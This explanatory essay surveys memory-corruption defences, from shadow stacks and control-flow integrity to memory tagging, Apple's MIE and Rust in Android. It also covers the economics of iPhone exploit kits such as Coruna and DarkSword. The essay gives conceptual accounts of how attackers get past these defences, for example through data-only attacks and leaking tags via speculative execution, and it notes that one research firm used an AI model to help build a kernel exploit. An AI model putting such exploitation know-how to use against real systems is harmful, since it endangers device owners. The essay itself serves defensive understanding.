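Fedora's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026) proposed turning on shadow stacks by default for machines with 11th-generation Intel processors, AMD Zen 3 processors, or newer. But a program and its libraries share one stack, so if any library present at startup isn't marked as compatible, the whole program runs without protection and the user gets no warning. If a protected program later tries to load an incompatible plug-in, the plug-in fails to load.

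In the ticket on the change (2026), members of Fedora's steering committee worried about that second case, naming Nvidia's graphics drivers and the prebuilt Python packages that users install from the internet. One predicted that people would say "Fedora is broken". In late July 2026 the committee approved the change by eight votes to none but postponed it from Fedora 45 to Fedora 46, on condition that the Nvidia and Python problems are fixed first.

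Even then, Firefox and Chrome won't benefit immediately. Neither is compatible with the shadow stack on Linux yet, partly because of their JavaScript compilers, which were also hard to reconcile with non-executable memory. Browsers are among the hardest programs to protect, and among those that most need protection because they run scripts from strangers. The proposal leaves indirect branch tracking for a later release.

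The slowdown that kept CFI out of ordinary software in 2005 has therefore mostly gone, at least for returns, but compatibility is still a problem in 2026.

### What canaries catch that shadow stacks miss

A canary and a shadow stack both guard the return address, and the shadow stack looks like the better guard, since it covers every function and doesn't rely on a random secret. Depuydt and colleagues tested whether it makes canaries redundant. They took about 14,000 small faulty programs from a public test suite and built them with two common compilers, Clang and GCC, with optimisation on and off. Then they counted how many overflows each defence caught:

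| Compiler and setting | Caught by canaries | Caught by the shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| Clang, optimised | 1,880 | 2,069 |
| Clang, not optimised | 4,182 | 2,073 |
| GCC, optimised | 899 | 1,102 |
| GCC, not optimised | 2,991 | 2,349 |

The canary figures are for the compilers' "strong" setting, which covers most functions that could overflow. The shadow stack did better on optimised programs, which is how developers normally ship them, and canaries did better on the rest. Across all compiler settings, 1,217 test programs had overflows that only the shadow stack caught, and 163 had overflows that only canaries caught.

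A canary can detect a short overflow that a shadow stack misses, because the overflow may overwrite the canary but stop before it reaches the return address. A canary can also protect other saved values that lie between it and the return address.

Much of the apparent benefit of canaries came from the way the compiler arranges variables. Compilers that add canaries also move arrays closer to them, as ProPolice did, but not when canaries are switched off. Depuydt and colleagues changed Clang to keep this arrangement but leave out the canaries, and the shadow stack then caught 3,185 overflows in optimised programs instead of 2,069.

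These are tests of accidental overflows, and Depuydt and colleagues say they don't support strong claims about security. An attacker who knows the return address could write the same value back and keep overwriting the data beyond it. The address would still match the copy on the shadow stack, so the function would return normally. Replacing canaries with shadow stacks could therefore make some data-only attacks easier, even though it protects returns better.

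### A closed route and an open goal

Researchers have usually found gaps like these one at a time, after the defence was built. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) tried to make the search systematic in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*. They call a defence fragile if it is liable to fail when its assumptions are false or only partly true. These assumptions may concern where people use the defence, what the attacker can do, or how the defence interacts with other software.

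They represent exploitation as a graph. Each point is something an attacker can do, such as read a particular kind of memory, and each link is an action that leads from one ability to another. Some actions need several abilities at once. For instance, an attacker may have to know where both a function pointer and the desired code are to overwrite the pointer usefully. The graph has more than 50 links that a defence could block.

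Jacobs and colleagues mapped 40 defences onto the graph, marking the links each one blocks and the links it assumes something else will block. A program then works out everything that an attacker who can supply input can reach. The attacker's three goals are to disclose information, get past access controls, and make the victim program carry out arbitrary computations. If any goal is still reachable under the defence's own assumptions, they count its design as fragile.

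By this test, CFI, shadow stacks and CET are all fragile, since each leaves all three goals reachable. CET's single label also lets attackers redirect a program to the start of whole functions. Jacobs and colleagues describe FineIBT combined with a shadow stack as one of the strongest forms of CFI in practical use. In the model, this combination blocks every way of taking over the program's jumps, but the goals remain reachable. Arm's pointer authentication for return addresses gives the same result as Intel's shadow stack.

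These results are consistent. Suppose a program keeps a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker who can use a bug to write to memory could overwrite a return address or a function pointer, or set that variable to "yes". A shadow stack blocks the attack on the return address, and precise CFI blocks the attack on the function pointer. Even if both work perfectly, the attacker can still change the variable. To make a goal unreachable, defenders have to block at least one step on every path to it.

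This also limits how much work a perfect defence can add for the attacker. If several paths lead to the same goal, a sensible attacker takes the open one that needs the least work. Suppose taking over a jump takes four weeks and a data-only attack on the same program takes ten (both figures are invented). CFI that makes the first path impossible raises the attacker's work from four weeks to ten, and no further improvement to CFI will raise it beyond that.

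Data-only attacks can also do more than change a variable. Jacobs and colleagues cite work by Hu and others showing that attackers can use corrupted data to control a program's existing loops, and so carry out arbitrary computations without leaving the permitted paths. How useful this is depends on the program, especially on whether the attacker can control its requests to the operating system.

The model makes CFI look better than it is in some ways and worse in others. It treats a coarse check and a precise one as equally effective if they block the same link, so it doesn't capture the weakness that Göktaş and colleagues found. But it also records only whether a path exists, not how much work the path takes. A goal can be reachable in the graph but too hard for most attackers to reach in a particular program, as with the Apache bug.

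The model is most useful for finding what happens when assumptions change. For example, a program might be written partly in C, with FineIBT and a shadow stack, and partly in Rust, whose rules prevent most memory errors. Each part is safe from control-flow takeover on its own. But a bug in the C part can corrupt a pointer that the Rust part later uses without checking, because Rust's rules are supposed to make such a pointer impossible. Mergendahl and others had already demonstrated this kind of attack before it was found automatically using the model.

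Graphics processors are another example. Many of them lack non-executable memory and let programs overwrite code, so an attacker can replace instructions without changing a pointer. This makes all the defences that guard jumps fragile, because they rely on a protection that ordinary processors have had for two decades.

The defences that held up best in the model act earlier, by preventing the invalid read or write that starts the attack. Some defences that act later also stop data-only attacks. One is data-flow integrity, which checks that each piece of data came from a part of the program allowed to write it. But it slowed programs by a factor of two to ten, and *WarGames in memory* lists it among the defences that failed because they were too slow.

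## Have memory tagging and memory-safe languages ended memory exploits?

Canaries, randomisation and control-flow checks all let the faulty read or write happen, then limit what an attacker gains from it. Two newer strategies target the faulty read or write itself. Memory tagging makes the processor check memory accesses while the program runs, and it works on existing C and C++ code. Memory-safe languages stop programmers from making most of these errors, but only in code written or rewritten in them.

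### Tags as locks and keys

Arm, whose designs are in nearly all phone processors, published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. Apple's *Adopt Memory Integrity Enforcement and Pointer Authentication*, a talk for app developers, explains it as a system of locks and keys. Every 16 bytes of tagged memory has a small number attached, the lock. Every pointer also carries a number, the key, in bits the address doesn't need. The processor allows an access only if the two numbers match, and otherwise the program crashes.

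When a program allocates space on the heap, the memory manager gives the space a tag and returns a pointer with the same tag. It gives neighbouring objects different tags, so if a program copies a 200-byte name into a 64-byte object, the copying fails when it reaches the next object. It also changes the tag when it reuses memory, so the tag on a stale pointer to a freed object no longer matches.

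This also makes tagging useful against data-only attacks, which control-flow integrity can't detect. To change an "administrator" variable by overflowing a nearby object, an attacker still has to make an invalid write, and the processor checks that write regardless of its purpose.

### A secret of four bits

An Arm tag has four bits, so it has 16 possible values. If an attacker's pointer lands on memory with a random tag, it has roughly a one in 16 chance of matching. That protection seems weak, given that attackers could guess even the 16 bits of early ASLR within minutes. They would need about nine guesses on average to find a four-bit secret that stayed fixed, and 16 if it changed after each guess.

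The memory manager gives neighbouring objects different tags, so an overflow from one into the next is always caught. When an attacker has to guess a tag, a wrong guess crashes the app and is logged. A wrong guess in the kernel, the core of the operating system, crashes the whole phone. A web server that restarts gives the attacker another try, but a journalist whose phone keeps crashing may take it to an expert. An exploit that needs two independent matches has only one chance in 256 of getting both.

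Having to guess a memory tag could make an exploit unprofitable for the hypothetical state buyer in the cost test. That buyer succeeded 80% of the time, valued each success at $1 million and spent $50,000 per target. If it has to guess one tag and gets a single try at each target, its success rate falls to 5%. Each attempt is then worth $50,000 on average, the same as it costs, so the buyer never recovers the development cost, however many targets it has.

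All of this assumes that the attacker has to guess the tags. An attacker who can read them first gets the 80% back. Information leaks exposed the same weakness in canaries and ASLR. Tags can be read without an ordinary bug, because modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. The processor discards the results of wrong predictions, but the discarded work leaves small timing differences that can reveal what was in memory, without causing a crash. Researchers used this to learn tags on Google's Pixel phones and get past MTE in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

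### What Apple built around the tags

Apple decided that the original MTE wasn't a good enough defence against attackers. One problem was that the processor didn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables, so an attacker could use a bug in a tagged object to change untagged memory. Apple worked with Arm on a revised specification, published in 2022, that makes this much harder.

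In September 2025 Apple launched Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a combination of revised tagging, memory managers that sort objects by type, and measures to keep the tags secret. MIE is on by default in the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Google had offered the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) a year earlier, but only to people who joined a programme for users at high risk.

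The typed memory managers came first, in the kernel with iOS 15 and elsewhere with iOS 17. To exploit a use-after-free, an attacker usually needs a different kind of object in the freed space. Apple's managers make this difficult by keeping different kinds in different regions of memory. There are too many kinds to give each its own region, so the managers group similar ones and shuffle the groups every time the device starts. An exploit that relies on two particular kinds sharing a region may work on one phone and fail on another.

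Sorting can't separate two small objects in the same group, so Apple uses tags for those. Large objects get whole pages of memory, which the operating system can protect without tags. Using tags only for small objects reduces the number of tag checks, and Apple designed the processor to handle the checks that remained.

MTE can report a tag mismatch immediately or a little later. Delayed reporting slows the program less, but it gives an attacker a moment to act after the bad access, so Apple uses only immediate (synchronous) checks.

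To keep the tags secret, Apple designed its processors so that a tag's value can't affect which instructions they run ahead of time, and its software frequently reseeds the random number generator that picks the tags. Completely blocking a more general timing leak, called Spectre variant 1, would have slowed the processors too much. Instead, Apple limited how far each such leak can reach, and it estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 of them to have a 95% chance of a workable exploit.

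Tags also take up memory. Four bits for every 16 bytes is about 3%, and *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive*, by the security training company 8kSec, gives the same figure for MIE. 8kSec puts the slowdown at zero, while Apple calls it minimal. Either way, it is far below the 116% that full memory safety added to C in the 2013 comparison. Apple achieved much of this by devoting chip area to MIE, which a company that buys its processors from another company can't easily decide to do.

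Memory tagging leaves some gaps by design. If one object contains both a name and an administrator flag, the processor allows an overflow from the name into the flag because both have the same tag. Apple says such bugs are extremely rare. Apps that manage their own memory are a more common problem. Apple's engineers told developers that "all bets are off" when an app uses its own memory manager. Many programs recycle objects to save time, and unless the programmer also changes the tag, a stale pointer's tag will still match the recycled object's.

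### Six chains that Apple couldn't rebuild

Apple's own attack team tested MIE from 2020 to 2025, first with theoretical attacks, then with simulations, and finally on prototype hardware. The team took six exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones and tried to make them work on a protected system.

The team couldn't rebuild any of the exploit chains. An attacker who loses one bug to an update can normally swap in another, but the team found that so many steps failed that no replacement bug would make the chain work again. MIE also stopped the chains early, before an attacker could do much to work around it.

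Old exploits are an easy test for a new defence, since their developers had never seen it. Some of the exploits that StackGuard stopped in 1998 needed only small adjustments to work again. Apple's team knew this, so it also picked recent flaws that looked most likely to survive MIE and tried every way it could think of to exploit them. The few effects that remained were too unreliable to build an exploit on. This was a much better test, but Apple was still testing its own product with the bugs it had available. Apple concluded that exploit chains would become "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain", not that they would disappear.

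### Calif's Mac exploit

Apple later brought MIE to its M5 processor for Macs. On April 25, 2026, Bruce Dang of the security company Calif found two flaws in the Mac's kernel. By May 1, the company had used an AI model to help develop a working exploit for macOS 26.4.1 on an M5 with kernel MIE switched on. Calif believes it was the first public kernel exploit on a Mac with this protection.

The exploit is a data-only attack that lets someone with an unprivileged user account take full control of the machine.

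Calif withheld the details until Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) then explained in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that both were in the code that lets a Mac use files on a server, and that a malicious server could trigger them. An earlier update, macOS 26.5, had fixed a different kernel flaw that Calif reported. That flaw wasn't part of the chain, as the security blog ironPeak points out, but it is easily mistaken for part of it because the credit appeared a few days before Calif announced its exploit.

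Broadly, one flaw could reveal data left in a piece of memory by an earlier use, and the other caused the kernel to treat one type of object as another. Tags are best at catching pointers that stray into neighbouring memory, and neither flaw starts that way. A tag records which pointers may use a piece of memory, but not whether that memory has been filled yet or what type of object it holds. Calif still had to get past MIE's other protections to gain full control, and Blazakis and colleagues describe this pair of bugs as especially powerful.

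The exploit shows that two good memory errors can be enough to get past MIE, though not that any memory error would work. It also shows that Apple's failure to rebuild six old exploit chains was weak evidence about chains that someone designs for MIE from the start.

The exploit's implications for iPhones were less clear in May. It required an attacker who could already run a program on the Mac. To attack an iPhone remotely, an attacker would also have to get in through a message or web page and escape the limits iOS puts on each app, and the two flaws made neither step possible.

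### Then the iPhone

In October, Calif demonstrated a series of attacks on iPhones at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) lists one-click attacks through Signal and iMessage among them. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* describes how a PDF sent through either app could compromise a phone running iOS 27.0.1. The result was a jailbreak in the older sense, the removal of Apple's restrictions on a phone. It survived a restart, which no iPhone jailbreak had done since iOS 9. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*, it also got past MIE, Apple's memory-tagging defence, and Apple responded with an update.

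On November 3 Calif published a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, such as politicians and journalists, that switches off some features and tightens protections on others. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, reports that a PDF arrived by AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices, and that Calif controlled the phone shortly after the user accepted the file. The phone was running a version before iOS 27.2 when the attack began. Calif says that 27.2 closes most of the holes its earlier jailbreak used, but installing it afterwards didn't remove the attackers, because they used another flaw to stay on the phone. Apple couldn't yet fix that flaw because Calif hadn't sent it the details. Nobody outside Calif seems to know whether the attack can succeed on a phone that already has 27.2.

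Stefan Esser, who is part of the team, said that in Lockdown Mode, PDFs from AirDrop or Safari open in Apple's Preview app, and that MIE protects Preview only when Lockdown Mode is on. Even a very good defence can be missing from the program that opens an attacker's file.

After these demonstrations, the objections about Macs and local access no longer hold, but the victim still has to do something at least once. By default, iPhones accept AirDrop files only from contacts, and if a user opens AirDrop to everyone, the phone switches this off after ten minutes. Esser thinks Lockdown Mode can weaken an attack that needs no action from the victim into one that needs a single tap.

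Calif's attackers are also researchers, so what they can do doesn't prove what spies are doing. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Esser called such statements mostly marketing. Real attacks on iPhones continue. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* that attackers had used a flaw before Apple had a fix, the second such flaw that year. But many iPhones in use are too old for MIE, so an attack on iOS didn't necessarily beat MIE.

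### What Rust excludes

Java and Python, which have been memory-safe for decades, check every access to a list and keep an object in memory as long as anything points to it. This slows programs down and gives programmers less control over the hardware, so developers kept using C and C++ for operating systems, browsers and video decoders.

Rust was designed for that kind of software. Each object in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the object when its owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow the object, but the compiler refuses to build the program unless it can work out that no borrower will outlast the object. This stops use-after-free bugs in ordinary Rust before the program reaches a user's phone. The compiler also rejects code that reads a variable before it has a value, or that lets one part of a program change an object while another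 part is reading it.

Overflows are harder to rule out in advance because the length of the input isn't known until the program runs. Rust checks buffer accesses as they happen and stops the program if one is out of bounds. An attacker may still crash the program, but can't overwrite its memory this way.

Here is how the two strategies deal with some common mistakes:

| Mistake | Memory tagging | Ordinary Rust |
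|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the neighbouring object | stops it | stops it |
| Overflow from one part of an object into another | misses it | stops it |
| Use of an object after the program frees it | usually stops it | compiler refuses it |
| Reading memory that nobody has filled | misses it | compiler refuses it |
| Forgetting to check the user's permissions | misses it | misses it |

Tagging has the great advantage that it covers C programs that nobody is ever going to rewrite.

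### How the errors get back in

The table says "ordinary Rust" because programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which lets them do a few things the compiler can't check, such as using a raw address. An operating system needs some unsafe code because it has to work with hardware and older C code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the unsafe share of Android's Rust at about 4%. Most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks, and reviewers can see from the marks which code needs closer checking.

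In 2025 Google nearly released its first memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's default memory manager would also have made the flaw harmless, because it surrounded the object with guard pages, which the program can't access. An overflow would therefore crash the program before reaching anything useful to an attacker. Those crashes had helped Google notice the bug, but the crash reports didn't clearly identify an overflow as the cause, which slowed the response.

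Attackers can also exploit programs that mix Rust and C, since a bug in the C part can corrupt a pointer that safe Rust code then relies on, as the fragility study found. Compilers have bugs too, and can occasionally accept a program that breaks the language's rules or translate a correct one into faulty machine code. A browser's JavaScript compiler is particularly hard to secure, because Rust's rules don't cover the machine code it produces, even if the compiler itself is perfect Rust.

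Other mistakes have nothing to do with memory. A server written in Rust could misread web addresses just as the servers that Nimda attacked did, and the compiler would not report an error.

### Android's figures

Android is the best-documented case of a large switch to safer languages. Its memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with the usual industry share of about 70%. Because the count also fell, an increase in other kinds of flaws can't fully explain the lower share.

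The difference between languages is larger. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, in CrabbyAVIF, or 0.2 flaws per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million, which is 5,000 times the Rust rate. Google cautiously reports the difference as more than 1,000-fold.

This rate is rough because it is based on a single flaw. By the usual statistics for rare events, finding one flaw is compatible with a true average of up to about five and a half, or 1.1 per million lines. Even at that rate, C and C++ would have about 900 times as many flaws per line. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its bugs, and Google's programmers may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. I doubt that either could account for a factor of hundreds.

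Four per cent of Android's 5 million lines of Rust are unsafe, which is 200,000 lines. If programmers made memory errors there at the same rate as in C, Android should have had around 200 flaws from unsafe Rust alone, but it has had one. The count was also low three years earlier, when Google (2022) had found no memory-safety flaws in Android's Rust and said it didn't expect the number to stay at zero forever.

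Vander Stoep argues that having fewer flaws also makes the other defences work better, because attackers get around those defences by combining flaws. Calif, for example, needed two flaws to get past MIE on the Mac. A rough count supports Vander Stoep's argument, because the number of possible pairs falls faster than the number of flaws. Cutting the flaws from 223 to 50, a fall of about 78%, cuts the possible pairs from 24,753 to 1,225, a fall of about 95%, though most pairs would be useless together.

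### Why new code matters more than old

Google did all this without rewriting Android. The Android Open Source Project says C, C++ and assembly make up over 70% of the platform's code. Szekeres and colleagues seem to have been right that rewriting all the old code was unrealistic, but they didn't foresee how much a company could gain while leaving most of it in place.

Bugs are concentrated in recent code because developers and outside researchers gradually find the flaws in older software, and few new ones appear if nobody changes it much. A comment in the online discussion *5 million Rust LOC* cites a 2024 Google figure that five-year-old Android code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

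If flaws disappear at a steady rate, a 7.4-fold drop in five years means they halve about every 21 months. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019. If it had stopped adding unsafe code altogether that year, the count would have fallen to about 30 in 2024 and would reach about four in 2029. The actual count for 2024 was under 50, which is close given that Google was still adding C++ throughout. Better testing probably also helped reduce the count.

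Rewriting old code first would have been slower and might have introduced new mistakes. Google does replace some old components that are unusually exposed to attack. Chrome's developers have replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, because this code handles data from untrusted sources.

Programmers also had a reason besides security to switch to Rust. Google found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that it had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. It compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but didn't assign the languages at random. With most earlier defences, developers had to accept some slowdown or broken software in return for security. Rust takes time to learn but then seems to save work, and by 2025 Google's programmers were adding slightly more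 Rust than C++ to Android.

The old code will still be around for a long time, and C++ continues to grow. The halving covers only the flaws people found with the effort they were making at the time. A much more thorough search could turn up flaws that have sat in old code for years, and a well-funded attacker doesn't need many of them.

Android's December 2026 update fixed 85 flaws. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists two memory errors among them that could let an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything. One was in the software that handles phone networks' internet-based calls, and the other was in a decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from the mid-1990s. Google had no reports that anyone had exploited them.

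## Did any defence make exploitation uneconomic?

Defences made exploitation uneconomic for some attackers, but usually only while those attackers had to pay for their own exploits. Self-spreading worms became rare, and ordinary criminals largely stopped using memory errors to break into PCs through the browser. Governments and the companies that sell them spyware kept buying exploits. In 2025 and 2026, two sets of iPhone exploits passed from spies to thieves, who began mass attacks on one of the best-defended consumer devices.

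### Why the big worms became rare

The Slammer and Blaster worms spread around the world in 2003 by exploiting memory errors in Microsoft software that accepted network connections. Once released, a worm takes almost no further work or money from its author, because each infected machine attacks others.

A worm outbreak grows only if each infected machine infects more than one other, on average, before someone cleans it up. Suppose an infected machine contacts 1,000 others, 2% of them have the flaw, and the exploit works on one in ten of those (all invented figures). It then infects two machines, and the worm spreads quickly. If a defence hides just over half of the 1,000 from the network, the average drops below one and the worm dies out. A defence that would barely slow down a spy with a single target can therefore stop a worm.

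Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which Microsoft released in August 2004, affected several of these numbers at once. By default, it turned on a firewall that blocks unsolicited incoming connections. It also encouraged people to use automatic updates and introduced non-executable memory.

Microsoft shipped all of this together, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects. The firewall probably had the largest effect at first. Few home PCs in 2004 had a processor that supported non-executable memory, while the firewall ran on all of them and blocked a worm regardless of how good its exploit was.

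Later outbreaks fit that explanation. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008, through a flaw Microsoft had fixed weeks earlier. WannaCry spread in May 2017 through a flaw Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, using an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. Both did much of their damage inside organisations, where computers accept connections from each other and updates are often slow. Windows already had canaries, non-executable memory and, on newer versions, address randomisation (ASLR) when each outbreak began.

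Worms are possible on modern phones too. In September 2026 Calif, the company that later demonstrated the iPhone attacks at Hexacon, described a worm that spreads through WeChat calls on iPhones and Android phones without any action by the victims. This was research, and criminals haven't released anything comparable.

### What happened to exploit kits for PCs

In the early 2010s, a criminal who couldn't write exploits could rent an exploit kit. The kit ran on a website, checked each visitor's browser and plug-ins, and picked an exploit that should work on them. Most of the exploits used published flaws in Internet Explorer, Java and the video and animation plug-in Flash. Criminals sent visitors to the kits through hacked websites and online ads.

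These kits had faded by the end of the decade, for several reasons. Browsers began updating automatically, so fewer visitors were using versions with old flaws. Browser makers blocked Java and restricted Flash, and Adobe ended support for Flash in 2020. Russian police arrested the author of Blackhole, the leading kit of its time, in 2013.

Mitigations contributed less directly. Newer browsers ran web pages inside a sandbox, which limits what a hijacked page can do to the rest of the computer, so an attacker often needed a second exploit to escape it. Kit sellers mostly adapted other people's published exploits, so they had less to copy when fewer people could write a complete chain of exploits and fewer of those who could published one.

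Removing Flash was more final than any of this, because nobody can exploit a program that isn't installed.

### Exploits have to compete with scams

A profitable exploit can still be a bad choice for a criminal who could earn more another way. Phishing messages trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. They need no memory error, they work on fully updated computers, and one message can go to millions of people. If a gang can make $1 million from phishing, an exploit that would make it $300,000 is uneconomic, even though it is profitable.

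In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley use this sort of reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although nearly all of them have some weakness an attacker could use. Many of those weaknesses, such as the occasional bank password that is a dog's name, aren't profitable to exploit at scale.

A decline in exploit kits is poor evidence that exploits stopped working. Criminals may have abandoned the kits because exploits were no longer profitable, or because scams were more profitable. In either case, a cheap supply of good exploits could bring them back.

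### Reading the price of an exploit

Software makers pay researchers to report flaws. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for exploit chains that do what the most sophisticated spyware does. It also pays bonuses for getting past Lockdown Mode, the iPhone's optional high-security setting, and for finding flaws in test versions of its software. Tsai's *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* quotes Apple as saying that these bonuses can take the total above $5 million.

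It's tempting to conclude that good iPhone exploits have become scarce. But prices can rise for two reasons:

- **Scarcer supply.** Better defences make exploits harder to build, so sellers have fewer to offer and buyers pay more for each.
- **Richer demand.** More governments want to read phones, or phones hold more money, so buyers offer more and sellers build more exploits.

Exploit prices rise whether supply falls or demand grows. The number of exploits sold should fall in the first case and rise in the second, but sellers don't publish those numbers, so a price list alone can't show which caused the increase.

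Apple has also paid researchers far less on average than the $2 million bounty it offers. Between 2020 and October 2025, it paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average of about $44,000 each, with several reports earning $500,000.

The pace of Apple's payments is equally hard to interpret. In October 2022 Apple said it had paid nearly $20 million in two and a half years, or about $8 million a year. The later total implies only about $5 million a year over the next three years. Researchers may have been finding fewer serious flaws, or they may have been selling them to spyware companies for more than Apple paid, which would have given Apple a good reason to double its top award.

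Peter Williams, general manager of Trenchant, the hacking division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, illegally sold eight hacking tools to the Russian broker Operation Zero. daily.dev's *An iPhone-hacking toolkit used by Russian spies*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, puts the price at $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per tool. Williams had stolen the tools, so the price needn't have covered what they cost to build.

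### Why governments kept buying

None of these prices would deter a government that badly wants to read a few people's messages. The hypothetical state buyer in the cost test needed three targets to recover a price of $2 million, and would need seven at $5 million.

Governments often don't have to pay the full development cost, either, because a spyware company can sell the same exploits to several of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes one such case, a chain of iPhone exploits called DarkSword. Google saw it used in Turkey in November 2025, in activity linked to the Turkish spyware company PARS Defense. In January 2026 a different customer of the company used it in Malaysia. Each extra customer spreads the cost, but makes it more likely that someone will notice the exploits and report the flaws to Apple.

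The buyers don't need much skill. Another group used DarkSword against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat website. Its code for choosing the right exploit had mistakes, and at one point it sent every phone the exploit for iOS 18.7, whatever version the phone was running. Google suspects that parts of the code were already months old when this group got it.

Defences haven't made exploits too expensive for governments. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) covers a report by the phone security company iVerify in which some of the people Apple had warned about spyware were not obvious targets. They included the children of a bus driver in Ottawa and a limousine driver in Australia. An attacker who had to ration very expensive attacks would be unlikely to choose them, though whoever did may have had reasons that nobody else knows about.

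### What it took to build Coruna

Coruna is an iPhone exploit kit that Google described publicly in March 2026. It covers phones running iOS 13.0, from September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, from December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists its 23 exploits, which combine into five full chains:

| What the exploit does | Number in the kit |
|---|---|
| Corrupts memory in the browser | 5 |
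| Gets past pointer authentication | 5 |
| Escapes the browser's sandbox | 2 |
| Attacks the kernel, the core of the operating system | 6 |
| Gets past the protection of the kernel's memory permissions | 5 |

Ten of the 23 exist only to defeat either pointer authentication or a layer that stops even a hijacked kernel from changing which memory can run as code. With the sandbox escapes included, more than half the kit is for defeating defences. The kit also has reusable modules for bypassing the rule against memory that is both writable and executable.

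Software updates added to the exploit developers' work. They needed five browser exploits to cover a little over four years of iPhone software, or roughly one for every ten months, because Apple fixed each underlying flaw in turn. They also needed five ways to bypass pointer authentication on different versions.

Microsoft had wanted exploits to be "expensive and scarce". Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* quotes iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole, who told WIRED that Coruna, an iPhone hacking tool, took millions of dollars to develop. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it. Defences had made exploit chains much more expensive to build, but some of the people who used Coruna didn't have to pay that cost.

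### From spies to thieves

Google followed Coruna through three very different owners in a single year, and DarkSword spread in much the same way:

| When | Who used the exploits | Whom they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | a customer of a spyware company (Coruna) | a few chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | a suspected Russian espionage group (Coruna) | selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
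| Late 2025 | criminals operating from China (Coruna) | anyone who opened their fake finance websites on a vulnerable iPhone |
| From November 2025 | at least two spyware customers, and a separate group (DarkSword) | people in Turkey, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia |
| From December 2025 | the same suspected Russian group (DarkSword) | visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| From May 2026 | a criminal advertising operation (both) | people who tapped its ads, in over 47 countries |

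Google doesn't know exactly how Coruna changed hands, but thinks its path suggests an active market for "second hand" exploits. A leak partly explains how DarkSword changed hands. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* describes how someone posted a version of it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in March 2026. From then on, people could get it without buying it.

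The exploits also kept working on many phones long after Apple had fixed the flaws. When Google first caught part of Coruna in February 2025, the spyware customer was using it to attack someone who hadn't updated, through a browser flaw Apple had fixed more than a year earlier.

Unlike the spies, the thieves wanted money. Their version of Coruna targeted at least 18 cryptocurrency wallet apps and searched a phone's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the lists of words that unlock wallets. Stolen cryptocurrency is usually hard to recover, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent card payment. Cryptocurrency has therefore raised the value of breaking into an ordinary person's phone, and no mitigation can prevent that increase.

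### How many iPhones?

When Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), its memory-tagging defence, in September 2025, it wrote, "There has never been a successful, widespread malware attack against iPhone." Apple said the only attacks it saw on the operating system itself came from mercenary spyware, which used exploit chains costing millions of dollars against a very small number of people (quoted in Willison, 2025).

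As far as is publicly known, Apple's claim about widespread attacks was true at the time. Google found the criminals' websites only at the end of that year. Apple's claim about mercenary spyware was weaker, because a suspected Russian espionage group had been using Coruna that summer, though Apple may not have known.

The claim about widespread attacks soon stopped being true. By March 2026, iVerify was calling Coruna's use the "first known mass iOS attack" (Nextgov, *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says*, 2026). Smalley reports that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from over 42,000 iPhones and other Apple devices (*Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, 2026).

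Many more phones were vulnerable. When researchers revealed DarkSword in March, iVerify estimated that about 221.5 million iPhones, or 14.2% of users, were running a version of iOS that DarkSword could attack, according to SecurityWeek. Most of their owners probably never visited a website that carried the exploits.

iVerify also offers scans that look for signs of infection. In November 2026 it reported 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers, and 0.7 per 1,000 at companies, which tend to enforce updates. About three-quarters of all the infections it found involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. The rest involved commercial spyware such as Pegasus, which its maker sells to governments.

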